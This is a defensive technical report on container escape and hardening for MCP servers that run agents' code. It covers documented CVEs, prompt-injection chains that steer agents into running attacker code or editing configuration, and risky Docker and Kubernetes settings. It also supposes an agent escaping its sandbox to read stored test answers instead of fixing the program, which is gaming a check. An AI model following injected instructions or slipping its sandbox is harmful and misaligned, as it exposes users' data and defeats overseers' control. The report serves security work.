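# Sandbox escape from MCP servers that run code for AI agents, and container hardening with seccomp, gVisor and Falco

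## What happens when an agent runs code through an MCP server?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code. Running code is the most general of these actions, because a model that can write and run a short program can clean a data set or test software without a special tool for each job. The same generality makes code dangerous, since a program that can read a spreadsheet can also read a password file if nothing prevents it. Developers therefore try to confine such programs to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. The usual sandbox is a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine they run on. A sandbox escape occurs when a program gets past those limits. Container hardening makes escapes harder to achieve or easier to notice.

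Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over the protocol. When the project released the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, before that release, described MCP as a de facto standard whose spread had outpaced its security model.

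### One request from start to finish

For example, a user might give an assistant a small spreadsheet of monthly sales and ask for the total. The agent application runs the model and handles the conversation with the user. (The specification calls this application the "host", but here that word refers to the host machine, the computer on which containers run.) The application contains a client, which handles the connection to an MCP server. The server offers a single tool, run_python, that takes a Python script and returns whatever the script prints. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that each client communicates with exactly one server, the full conversation stays with the agent application, and the application enforces security policy and consent. In this example, the server receives the script but none of the conversation that led to it.

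The exchange usually starts with discovery. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server answers with each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema that defines the arguments. The application places this information before the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can pick the tool and write the arguments on its own reading of the user's request. Here the model writes a one-line script with the sales figures in it, and the client sends this message:

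```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_python",
    "arguments": { "code": "print(sum([1200, 950, 1410]))" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The line that carries the code matters most for security. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. For a weather tool that takes a city name, validation can exclude nearly everything harmful. For run_python, it can check that the argument is a string and perhaps that it is not too long. A script that adds three numbers and a script that searches the disk for credentials both satisfy the schema.

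The MCP specification recommends that the application show the user a tool call's inputs before sending it, and that a human always be able to deny the call. An application can conform to the protocol without doing either. These recommendations suit scripts less well than calendar entries, which a user can check at a glance, because approving a script means reading a program, possibly many times in an afternoon. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes consent fatigue.

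The server then runs the script, collects the output ("3560") and returns it as text. The client passes the text to the model, which writes the answer for the user. If the script had crashed, the result would have carried an error flag. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. This loop makes data analysis less tedious, but it also helps whoever writes a hostile script, since an error such as "permission denied" shows which approach is blocked, and the next call can try another.

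The protocol does not link one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version removed both the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, so earlier accounts of MCP are out of date on these points. To keep a Python session alive with the user's data already loaded, a server now issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who holds the handle can use it, so a leaked handle to a run_python session would give access to a live interpreter and the user's data in it. The *Tools* page therefore advises making such handles hard to guess and limiting their lifetime.

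### Two ways to connect

The specification defines two standard transports, which carry messages between client and server. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that the messages mean the same on both. The transports differ in who starts the server and who can reach it.

With the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client writes one message per line to the server's standard input, and the server replies on standard output, where it may write only valid MCP messages. If the server exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it. On an ordinary desktop, the subprocess runs under the user's own account and can reach the user's files as soon as it starts, before the model has called any tool. The application's launch command can instead start a container with the server inside.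 The standard streams then pass through the container's boundary, and the protocol works as before.

With the other transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs as an independent process that can serve many clients, on the same machine or across the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to send each request as its own HTTP POST to a single address. Headers repeat the method and the tool name, so a gateway can route or refuse a request without reading its body. An organisation could use these headers to block run_python for everyone except its analysts. To judge whether a particular script is harmful, the gateway would normally have to read the body, which contains the script.

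A server that listens for HTTP requests on a laptop can also be attacked through the laptop's web browser. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker changes the IP address that a web page's domain name points to, so that the browser sends the page's requests to a program on the user's machine. The specification therefore requires servers to check the header that shows which site a request came from. It also recommends authentication and, for local servers, accepting connections only from the same machine. Without these precautions, a stranger's web page could submit a script to a run_python server.

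Whether a server uses stdio or HTTP does not determine where the script runs. A stdio server can forward the script to a remote data centre, and an HTTP server can run it inside its own process.

### The kernel and the parts of a container

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, processes and devices, which ordinary programs cannot access directly. When a Python script opens a file, the interpreter makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches to a privileged mode, and the kernel checks whether the process has permission, opens the file if so, and returns the result. Linux has more than three hundred system calls, and the kernel code that handles them runs with full access to the machine.

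Linux has no single object that corresponds to a container. Container software assembles one from several kernel features:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of some part of the system. In its own process namespace a program sees only its fellow processes, and in its own mount namespace it sees only the files that the container's creator has put there. Other namespaces cover networks and user identities.
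- Control groups, or cgroups, meter and limit consumption. They can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a container, which prevents a runaway script from starving its neighbours.
- Capabilities divide the power of root, the all-powerful Linux user, into about forty separate privileges. One allows a process to change the ownership of files, another to load code into the kernel. A process can be root in name and still lack most of them.

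The container runtime puts these parts together. When a user starts a container with Docker, the best-known container software, Docker's background services pass the job to a small program named runc. Runc creates the namespaces, attaches the container's files, sets the cgroup limits and drops the unwanted capabilities. It also installs a seccomp profile, a list of rules the kernel uses to allow or refuse a process's system calls. Then it starts the program inside the container and exits, and the kernel enforces the restrictions from then on.

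This arrangement makes containers light, since starting one takes little more work than starting a process, but it is also their main weakness. Every container on a host sends its system calls to the same kernel, which records each process's namespaces and capabilities in its memory. A script that exploits a kernel flaw to change those records can grant itself the missing privileges and escape its namespaces. All containers also share the kernel's page cache, which holds file contents in memory, so damage to a shared page can spread beyond the container that caused it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and gVisor places a substitute kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so the containers share the virtual machine's kernel.

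### Three places for the script to run

The simplest run_python server executes the script without a sandbox, either in the server's own process on the host machine or in a child process under the same account. The script doesn't need to exploit a flaw to read the user's documents, cloud credentials and SSH keys (the files that log a developer in to other machines), because it has the same file access as the user.

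Running the whole server in a container hides those files from the script, but the script still shares the container with the server. Unless the server's author has separated the two, the script can read the server's secrets and change its files, which can affect later calls, including those of other users. If the script runs inside the server's process, it can also write forged replies to the output stream.

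Running each call in a fresh container addresses this problem. The server stays outside, asks the runtime for a new container, passes in the script, collects the output and deletes the container, along with anything the script tampered with inside it. This delays every call, and variables are lost between calls unless the server keeps the container alive behind a handle. The server also needs authority to create containers, which on a standard Docker installation amounts to root on the host machine. This design therefore suits a trustworthy server that runs untrusted scripts, but a server that may itself be malicious belongs in its own container.

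The example in the rest of this report is a run_python server in a single Docker container with default settings, where each script runs as a child process of the server. Docker gives the server process fourteen Linux capabilities, applies a standard seccomp profile, and runs it as root unless the image names another user. It allows outbound internet connections and sets no limit on memory or processor time. The host's folders are not visible inside the container unless someone mounts them.

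Sandbox escape means that code inside a sandbox gains access to something outside it that it was not meant to reach. In the example, a script escapes if it reads a file on the host machine, starts a process there or enters another container. A script that deletes the server's own files does damage without escaping. So does one that leaks the sales figures to an outside address over the open network connection, since the settings permit this.

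An agent can also cause harm outside the container even if no code escapes from it. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a malicious file in a public GitHub repository redirected a coding assistant, which then used a second tool to extract data from private repositories. They note that sandbox isolation did not help because the agent already had the privileges the attack required. Similarly, a script run through run_python can print text addressed to the model, and the model may act on it with other tools that run outside the container. Hardening the container doesn't prevent this, so the NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.

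### Where hostile code comes from

Hostile code can reach the server even when the user, as in the example, only wants a total. The best-documented route is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. A cell in the sales spreadsheet might contain such text, and the model might then write the script that the cell describes. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the protocol, which sets no boundary between instructions and data, and to models, which cannot reliably tell the two apart.

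A case from the chip maker NVIDIA shows how a prompt can lead to code execution, in a system built before MCP was common. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team (staff who attack their own systems to find weaknesses) examined an internal analytics tool that used PandasAI, a library that turns plain-language questions into Python and runs the result. The library filtered the generated code for dangerous operations. The team wrote a prompt that evaded the instructions meant to keep the model on topic and made it produce code of the team's choosing. That code bypassed the filter by calling functions in untrusted libraries that the trusted ones had imported, and ran arbitrary commands on the machine. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2024-12366.

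The library's maintainers responded by adding another check, in which a language model judges whether code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the check open to bypass and the isolation essential. This seems right for a general-purpose language such as Python, because an attacker needs to find only one indirect way of reaching a forbidden function that the filter doesn't anticipate. However, this does not show that every container is secure enough, and the team did not test one in its exercise.

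An attack can also originate with the server itself. MCP servers are often downloaded from public registries, and with stdio the agent application launches them directly, so a malicious server can run harmful code at start-up, before the agent calls any tool. It can also manipulate the model through its tool descriptions. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's messages, although the two servers had no connection with each other. To avoid notice, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. The same method could get an agent to send an attacker's script to a legitimate run_python server.

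Flaws in client software add to the risk. Shen and colleagues cite CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in the widely used connection package mcp-remote that let a malicious server run commands on the client's machine. Confining run_python to a container would not have protected the client, because those commands ran outside that container.

The remaining origin involves no attacker. A model pursuing a goal may use something it was told, or expected, to leave alone because doing so is quicker. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass a set of tests, and the expected answers are stored on the host machine. Reading the answers is quicker than repairing the program, but if they are outside the container, the agent has to escape to read them. The model need not intend any harm, and a filter that looks for injected instructions would find none. Such an agent may also be more persistent than a prepared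 script, because it can read each error message and revise its approach.

The kernel receives system calls from a process and has no record of whether text in a spreadsheet cell, a malicious server or the model's own planning led to them. A boundary at the system-call level therefore has the advantage of not depending on a correct guess about anyone's intentions.

### Execution without a break-in

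To run code on a conventional web service, an attacker normally has to find a flaw that turns input into commands. Security teams treat such flaws as emergencies. The NSA classes them as arbitrary code execution, which is generally considered high severity, and warns that they can easily arise in MCP environments. A run_python server provides code execution as its advertised function. According to an earlier version of the MCP specification, quoted in TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, MCP can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", and the protocol cannot itself enforce its principles of consent and tool safety.

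To break out of a conventional service's container, an attacker first needs a flaw that lets them execute code, then a flaw or setting that lets them escape. Run_python already executes code, so they need only the second. It also makes the usual signs of trouble less reliable, because an unfamiliar program starting up is suspicious in a web server's container but normal in this one. Monitoring tools such as Falco, which watch system calls and raise alerts, have to account for this.

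The change can also make kernel flaws more urgent to patch. Many of these flaws are "local", meaning that an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Administrators of single-purpose servers often patch them after the remotely exploitable ones because they reasonably assume that no stranger can run anything there. On a machine that hosts run_python, anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to run a program.

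## How do flaws in MCP servers let code run outside the sandbox?

A container confines only the processes inside it. In an MCP system, the agent application, the other servers it has launched and, in some designs, the server that creates the containers all run outside the container. An attacker who controls the input to one of these parts may be able to run code on the host machine without breaking out of the container. A stricter seccomp profile on the container would not stop such an attack, because the attacker's code never runs inside it.

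### Command injection in the server that manages the sandbox

The MCP server node-code-sandbox-mcp runs JavaScript for agents inside Docker containers, but the server runs on the host machine and controls Docker from there. According to *CVE-2025-53372* (2025), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, the server built commands as text and passed them to a shell, the program that interprets them. It inserted the arguments of tool calls into these commands without checking them.

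This mistake allows command injection. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell, such as ending one command and starting another, so an attacker can add a command by including them in an argument. The shell runs the added command on the host machine with the server's privileges, so the attacker doesn't need to break the container meant to hold the agent's code.

If run_python worked this way and took the name of an existing container as a second argument, an attacker could inject a command through the name while the script only added three sales figures. A filter that examined the script would find nothing wrong, and the injected command would run with the server's root-equivalent control of Docker.

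Versions up to 1.2.0 contain the flaw, and version 1.3.0 fixes it. GCVE's *GHSA-5w57-2ccq-8w95*, a copy of the original GitHub advisory, recommends starting the program directly and passing each argument as a separate item. No shell then interprets the arguments, so shell special characters in them have no effect. This is more reliable than deleting dangerous characters, because the developer does not have to think of every one. The program can still treat an argument as an option, and some programs have options that run other commands, so a server should also refuse any container name it did not issue.

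Running the server in its own container would help only if the server couldn't control Docker. Servers that manage containers usually control Docker through its control socket, and an attacker who takes over the server gets the same control.

### A Python sandbox that shares a process with the server

The mcp-run-python server, from the Pydantic AI project, does the same job as the run_python example but without a container. It uses Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a format that lets a JavaScript program run code from other languages in a restricted area of memory. The whole server runs in Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system.

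WebAssembly prevents the Python interpreter from reading or writing memory outside its own area, but Pyodide also lets Python code call JavaScript. This is useful on a web page, where Python may need to change what the user sees. In an MCP server, however, that JavaScript is the server itself. Natan Nehorai of the security company JFrog found that nothing separated the Python code from the server. According to JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001653030* (2026), any script can use Pyodide's functions to alter the JavaScript environment and take over the server. An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2026-25905, for tool shadowing, in which a false tool replaces a legitimate one and receives the model's requests and data.

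The server's developers also gave Deno looser settings than the task required. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001653029* (2026) describes a companion flaw, CVE-2026-25904, that lets the Python code contact the host machine's localhost interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Databases and development tools often accept local connections without a password, on the assumption that only the machine's owner can make them. An attack that sends requests through a server in this way is called server-side request forgery.

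Both flaws have a medium severity score of 5.8 out of 10, although the text of the GitHub advisory for the takeover, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026), calls it critical. The score assumes that an attack is difficult, needs some user action and does limited damage. The score seems reasonable for a server that works alone, because Deno's remaining permissions still restrict a script that has taken it over. It seems too low for an agent with access to email or source code, because a hijacked server can mislead the model into using those tools for the attacker.

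The maintainers have archived the project, and JFrog considers a fix unlikely. Kodem's *CVE-2026-25905* lists no configuration that would solve the problem, so users have to disable the bridge in the source code or move execution to a separate sandbox, such as a container. The server has to stay outside that container, or a script could still hijack the server.

### Path checks that let the wrong files through

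The Filesystem server, one of the MCP project's reference servers, lets an agent read and write files in directories that the user has approved. The server's own code enforces this limit by comparing each requested path with the approved directories. The kernel does not enforce it, so the server can open every file that the user can. *EscapeRoute*, Elad Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in the path comparison.

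CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server checked whether a path was inside an approved directory by comparing only the path's opening characters. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this naive prefix matching. If a user approved a directory named "sales", a neighbouring directory named "sales-private" would also pass, because its name starts with the same letters.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links, small files that redirect any program that opens them to another path. The server tried to check where a link led before allowing access, but according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109*, its error-handling code could accept the path even when this check failed. A link inside an approved directory could then lead to a file outside it. Wiz scores this flaw 8.4, well above the scores for mcp-run-python. Cymulate warns that it could lead to code execution, which is plausible because an attacker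 who can write to any of a user's files can change one that the machine later runs.

Release 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). In general, a sound path check resolves all links first, compares whole directory names and refuses access whenever a step fails. Even then, another program may replace the file with a link after the check but before the server opens it. A simpler safeguard is to run the Filesystem server in a container that holds only the approved directories, so that a faulty check can expose nothing else.

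The flaw also matters to run_python users if the two servers share a folder. A script in the run_python container could create a link in that folder. Inside the container, the link would lead only to the container's own files, but a vulnerable Filesystem server on the host would follow it to the host's files.

### Configuration that becomes a command

An agent application starts each stdio server using a command, a list of arguments and sometimes environment variables from its configuration. Anyone who can change that configuration can choose a program for the application to run. Cantina, a security company, quotes code from the official Python and TypeScript SDKs that passes these fields directly to the function that starts a process. The TypeScript code explicitly avoids a shell, which is the fix recommended in the node-code-sandbox-mcp advisory, but this does not help when the attacker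 chooses the program itself.

Cantina names three conditions for an attack: the product launches servers from configuration, untrusted input can reach that configuration, and the launched program has meaningful privileges on the host machine. Ordinary desktop applications meet the first and third conditions by design, so their safety depends on who can write the configuration.

The built-in agent in the code editor Windsurf could edit the editor's MCP configuration file. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes an attack (CVE-2026-30615) that begins when a user copies a legitimate-looking prompt from a hostile website. The site shows the user one text but returns another when Windsurf fetches the page. The hidden text contains instructions for the agent to add an MCP server to the configuration file. In OX's demonstration, Windsurf made the change without showing it to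 the user and immediately ran the new entry's command. OX calls the attack "zero-click", although the user has to copy the prompt first.

The makers of Cursor, another code editor, disclosed a similar chain from prompt injection to a new server entry. Cantina reports that their fix stops the agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval. This directly addresses the error, which was letting the agent edit a file that determines which programs run. The fix still relies on the user to read the request before approving it. Blocking the agent from writing to the file at all would remove that dependence but would be somewhat less convenient.

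A sandboxed script could exploit the same weakness if its container shared a project folder that included the configuration file. The script would add an entry containing the attacker's command and finish normally. The agent application, which runs outside the container, would launch that command the next time it read the file.

Web platforms for building agents face a related problem, because strangers may be able to submit configuration to them. OX tested several:

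- Letta's web interface offered only HTTP connections to MCP servers, but its back end also accepted stdio. OX logged in as an ordinary user, changed the connection type in a request and ran commands on Letta's production servers.
- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and the token was enough to submit a stdio configuration. OX found 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet.
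- Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past these controls with an option of npx, a permitted program that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. The option made npx run another command.

Upsonic, a framework for building agents, also permitted npx and had the same weakness, according to a press article on longform.social. Allowing only approved programs gives little protection if one of them is designed to run other programs.

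### The dispute over the standard-input transport

OX published these cases in April 2026 as symptoms of a single flaw in the stdio transport. According to OX, the official software kits start the configured command before finding out whether it behaves like an MCP server. If it doesn't, the developer sees an error, but the command has already run. OX argues that developers get no warning of this and that every product built on the kits is exposed to the same danger.

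OX asked Anthropic to change the kits. It suggested that they either limit users to commands the developer had configured in advance, or require the developer to set an option with "unsafe" in its name before running arbitrary commands. OX contends that such a change would protect every dependent project at once.

According to OX, Anthropic declined, described the behaviour as "expected", and said it considered the stdio model a secure default and left developers to clean input. The VentureBeat article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* records only the word "expected" from Anthropic itself, so the longer explanation comes from its critic, OX. Anthropic was also no longer the protocol's sole steward, having given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

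According to the MCP project's security policy, a malicious stdio server already has code execution "by virtue of being run", and a malicious client already controls the server process it started, so the official kits do not try to protect either from the other. Anyone who runs stdio servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that isolation separately, because the transport "is not a sandbox". Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The policy still treats sandbox escapes and injection flaws in the official kits as vulnerabilities.

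Both sides agree on what the code does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse. The maintainers have a good case that the transport is meant to launch programs. Doing so gives an attacker nothing new when only the user can edit the configuration. On this view, the errors lie in LangFlow, which let strangers submit a configuration, and in Windsurf, which let a web page influence one. The individual fixes support this view because LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT all patched their own products while the transport stayed unchanged.

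OX's best evidence is that so many separate teams made the same mistake. Adding a warning to the kit would take little effort and might have alerted some of them, although it would not make any input safe. OX also suggests a list of permitted commands, but this would need care, as its own test of Flowise shows. Cantina recommends that users choose from a catalogue of approved servers and that the platform supply the entire command, including the arguments. This would have stopped the npx trick, because the attacker could not have added an option.

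To help keep dangerous commands out of the configuration, the Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full, with its arguments and a warning, before running it. This helps when a user installs a server from a link, but it helps less if the user cannot judge the command, and it does not cover an agent that edits the configuration file directly. Malicious servers can also get into registries. OX submitted a test entry representing a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

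OX's largest figures are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. It cites 150 million downloads, but most of those copies may never receive configuration from a stranger. According to the VentureBeat article, OX extrapolated its estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances from about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. Its list of ten CVEs contains nine different numbers, because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. OX provides stronger evidence by running commands on six live platforms and making more than 30 disclosures. Some maintainers responded slowly. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

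### When a malicious server attacks the client

In CVE-2025-6514, the mcp-remote flaw mentioned earlier, the attack comes from the server. The mcp-remote package connects applications that support only local servers to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client a web address to open for authorisation. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* explains that mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system's shell. A malicious server could therefore return an address crafted to make the shell run a command.

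The developers had treated the address as harmless data because it was part of the login procedure, even though an untrusted server supplied it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 contain the flaw. In a July 2025 headline listed in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-53110*, The Hacker News reported more than 437,000 affected downloads. Like OX's count, this figure measures the package's reach, not the number of successful attacks.

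A malicious server can use a login address to cause harm even without a shell. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server can direct a client to addresses inside a private network. One of these, which major cloud providers use to give virtual machines information about themselves, can return cloud credentials. The guidance tells developers of clients that run on servers to consider this risk. It recommends requiring encrypted connections, blocking private addresses and applying the same checks to every redirect. It also advises against writing the address checks by hand, because attackers can write one address in several numerical forms and hand-written checks often miss some of them.

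As a second barrier behind these checks, an operator can confine the agent application itself or route its traffic through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

### How common are these flaws?

Articles on MCP security often repeat that 43% of MCP servers allow command injection. The earliest source for the figure appears to be *MCP Servers* (2025), a blog post that the security company Equixly published on 29 March 2025, four months after Anthropic introduced the protocol. Equixly had spent about a month assessing "some of the most popular" servers. It reported that 43% of the implementations it tested allowed command injection, 30% allowed unrestricted URL fetching, 22% allowed access to files outside the intended directories and 5% had other problems.

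In the post, Equixly does not say how many servers it tested, which ones they were, how it selected them or what it counted as a flaw, so other researchers cannot repeat the work. The percentages add up to exactly 100, which is unlikely if each is a share of servers, because a server can have several flaws or none. They would make more sense as shares of all the flaws found. In that case, command injection would be the most frequent type, at 43% of flaws, and the proportion of servers affected would remain unknown.

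Counts from two other vendors do not show that Equixly's percentage holds for a larger sample. Backslash Security reports "dozens of instances" of servers that allowed arbitrary commands on the host machine, and ranks excessive permissions and command injection as the second most common issue it found. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* refers to an analysis of thousands of servers and lists command injection among six kinds of weakness. All three companies sell products or services that address the problem, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

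The advisories show that experienced developers make these errors, including the maintainers of the project's reference server. A reliable estimate of how common these errors are would need a random sample of servers from a public registry, a published list of those servers, and a test of whether untrusted input can reach each flaw. It would also need to separate servers that run directly on the host machine from those in a container, because the same injected command does far more damage on the host.

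Equixly also reports in its post that 30% of the development teams it notified released fixes, 45% called the risks "theoretical" or "acceptable", and 25% did not reply. The same doubts about its sample apply to these figures.

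## Which container settings expose the host machine?

A container can expose the host machine even without the coding mistakes that most of the attacks described so far relied on, because whoever starts the container can switch off parts of the boundary. People usually do this for a practical reason, such as an agent's task failing with "permission denied". Someone finds an option that makes the error go away, and the option stays in the configuration. AI models have exploited several of these settings in tests.

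### Privileged mode

Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of the boundary between a container and its host. According to Docker, it grants every Linux capability and access to all the host's devices. It also turns off the default seccomp profile and the protections of AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel components that check operations against a policy. Red Hat says privileged mode also exposes sensitive files under /proc, a directory through which the kernel reports on the system and accepts some settings.

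Docker warns that a privileged container can take control of the whole system. A script in the container that can open the host machine's disk as a device can read and change everything stored on it. An operator who checks only the container's process list may miss this exposure, because the container keeps its own namespaces and the list looks as short as it would without privileged mode.

Privileged mode exists for special cases such as running Docker inside a container. An agent that builds and tests container images may need to do this, but a virtual machine with its own Docker installation suits it better, because a privileged container there shares only the virtual machine's kernel. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* likewise notes that restricting privileges matters less when the workload is isolated from the underlying kernel.

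Other users run a container in privileged mode to give it access to a graphics processor or to allow one blocked operation. Docker's `--gpus`, `--device` and `--cap-add` options grant narrower access for these purposes. However, `--device` allows both reading and writing by default, so passing in the host machine's main disk exposes the same files as privileged mode does.

### The Docker socket

Docker's control socket is a special file that connects programs to Docker's background service, which normally runs as root. A run_python server that starts a fresh container for each script needs access to the socket, as does a tool that reads other containers' logs. The common shortcut is to mount the socket inside their containers.

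Mounting the Docker socket inside a container gives that container full control of Docker. According to Docker, anyone with this control can start a new container with the host machine's entire file system mounted and change it without restriction. Strict settings on the first container do not prevent this, because they do not apply to the second. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent it either, because the read-only flag protects only the socket file, and programs can still send instructions through the socket.

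Defenders should look for "docker.sock" in a container's list of mounts and for the option `--use-api-socket`, which mounts the socket and also passes in login details. If operators expose Docker's control interface over the network, containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. Quarkslab's *Why is exposing the Docker socket a really bad idea* warns of root access only on Linux, because Docker Desktop manages containers differently on Windows and macOS. On those two systems, an attacker would control the virtual machine that runs the containers and any of the user's folders shared with it.

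A safer design places a small broker program outside the sandbox. The broker accepts only a script and chooses the image, mounts and other settings itself. Docker advises particular care with parameters in such services, because a crafted value could make Docker create a container of the attacker's choosing. Docker's rootless mode, which runs the background service under an ordinary account, reduces the damage if the broker fails.

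### Writable host folders

An assistant that edits a project needs the project's files, so users mount its folder in the container, which Docker calls a bind mount. Docker warns that bind mounts are writable by default and that processes in the container can use them to change or delete important system files on the host.

The risk depends on the folder. A home directory holds SSH keys and shell start-up files. A script that can write to the start-up files can add commands that run outside the container the next time the user opens a terminal. A project folder is safer, but it may contain build scripts that the user later runs on the host machine, or the MCP configuration file discussed earlier.

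Data that a script only needs to read, such as the sales spreadsheet, belongs in a read-only mount, and results can go to a separate output folder. For an agent that edits code, the user can mount a copy of the project and review the changes before merging them into the original. If data has to last between calls but no other program on the host needs it, a volume is better than a bind mount. Docker manages the volume's storage, so the operator does not expose an existing host folder.

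### Extra capabilities and the host's process list

Docker already gives containers a generous fourteen capabilities by default. Red Hat notes that the runc specification keeps only three, which suggests Docker chose the longer list so that more existing software would work. Operators create larger problems when they add capabilities to Docker's list.

Mounting a file system requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so a tool that attaches cloud storage as a folder may need it. This capability also permits many unrelated administrative operations, which brings it closer to privileged mode than any other single capability. The operator can avoid granting it by mounting the storage on the host machine and passing only the resulting folder into the container. CAP_SYS_MODULE is even more dangerous because it lets a process load code into the kernel, and a tool that runs Python scripts does not normally need it.

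Debugging tools often need CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process inspect and control other processes. They may also need to see processes outside their container, which `--pid=host` allows by sharing the host machine's process namespace. A script in the container can then list every program running on the host with its command line, which sometimes includes passwords. If the container also has CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the script may be able to read those programs' memory or take control of them.

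Docker also lets a debugging container join the process namespace of just one other container, which is enough when only that container has a fault. Docker's example adds CAP_SYS_PTRACE and turns seccomp off. A person might reasonably accept those settings for an hour, but they are a poor permanent configuration for an agent's tool. For routine monitoring, a program outside the sandbox can collect the metrics and return only a report.

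### Broad permissions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. It starts them in pods of one or more containers. Every pod has a service account, which is an identity for programs, and by default Kubernetes places a token for that account inside the pod. Any script in the pod can read the token and use it to send requests to the cluster.

The cluster's access rules determine what those requests can do. An agent that diagnoses faults needs to read logs, and a run_python server may need to create a pod for each script. If an administrator gives either of them a broad role, any hostile script that finds the token gets that role too.

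*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends read-only roles confined to one Kubernetes namespace, which is a division of the cluster and unrelated to kernel namespaces. These roles exclude running commands in other pods, reading secrets, issuing tokens and accessing the objects that define permissions, because each can lead directly to greater privileges. Permission to create pods deserves the same caution, because whoever creates a pod chooses its settings, including privileged mode and mounts of host folders.

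Kubernetes can refuse such pods if the administrator enforces a suitable policy. Its Baseline policy forbids privileged containers, shared host namespaces and host folders. The stricter Restricted policy also requires containers to run as an unprivileged user and drop nearly all capabilities.

Access rules cannot restrict requests by their content. For example, they can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but they cannot stop it from setting that number to zero. Podala Narasimha therefore adds an admission policy, which makes the cluster inspect each request before accepting it. The policy applies even if a script steals a token and bypasses the agent's normal tools. The paper presents no measurements, so it does not show how well the whole design would withstand an attack.

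### A hardened configuration for run_python

The following command starts the run_python server with much tighter settings. It uses the stdio transport, and the host machine provides one folder of spreadsheets.

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/sales,dst=/input,readonly \
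  --memory 1g --memory-swap 1g --cpus 1 \
  --pids-limit 128 \
  --network none \
  run-python
```

The `--user` option makes the server and its scripts run as an unprivileged user. Without it, they run as root, and on a default installation the kernel treats root in a container as the same user as root on the host machine. A script that reached a host file by mistake would have root's rights to it. The user ID 10001 should not belong to a real user on the host machine, or the script would have that user's rights. The option can break images that need to write to folders owned by root.

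A user namespace adds protection by mapping root inside the container to an unprivileged user outside it. This is especially useful for images that must run as root. Docker leaves the feature off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for the whole installation, so it does not appear in the command. Defenders should watch for `--userns=host`, which turns it off again for one container. The mapping often causes trouble with shared folders, because files the user owns on the host appear to belong to someone else inside the container.

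Dropping all capabilities removes root's remaining special powers, such as changing a file's owner or ignoring file permissions. An unprivileged process normally lacks these powers, but it could gain some by starting a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner. Red Hat notes that processes cannot recover dropped capabilities even in this way. Package installers may fail without these capabilities, so developers should install software when they build the image. Some network tools may also fail. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* gives the example of utilities that create raw network packets.

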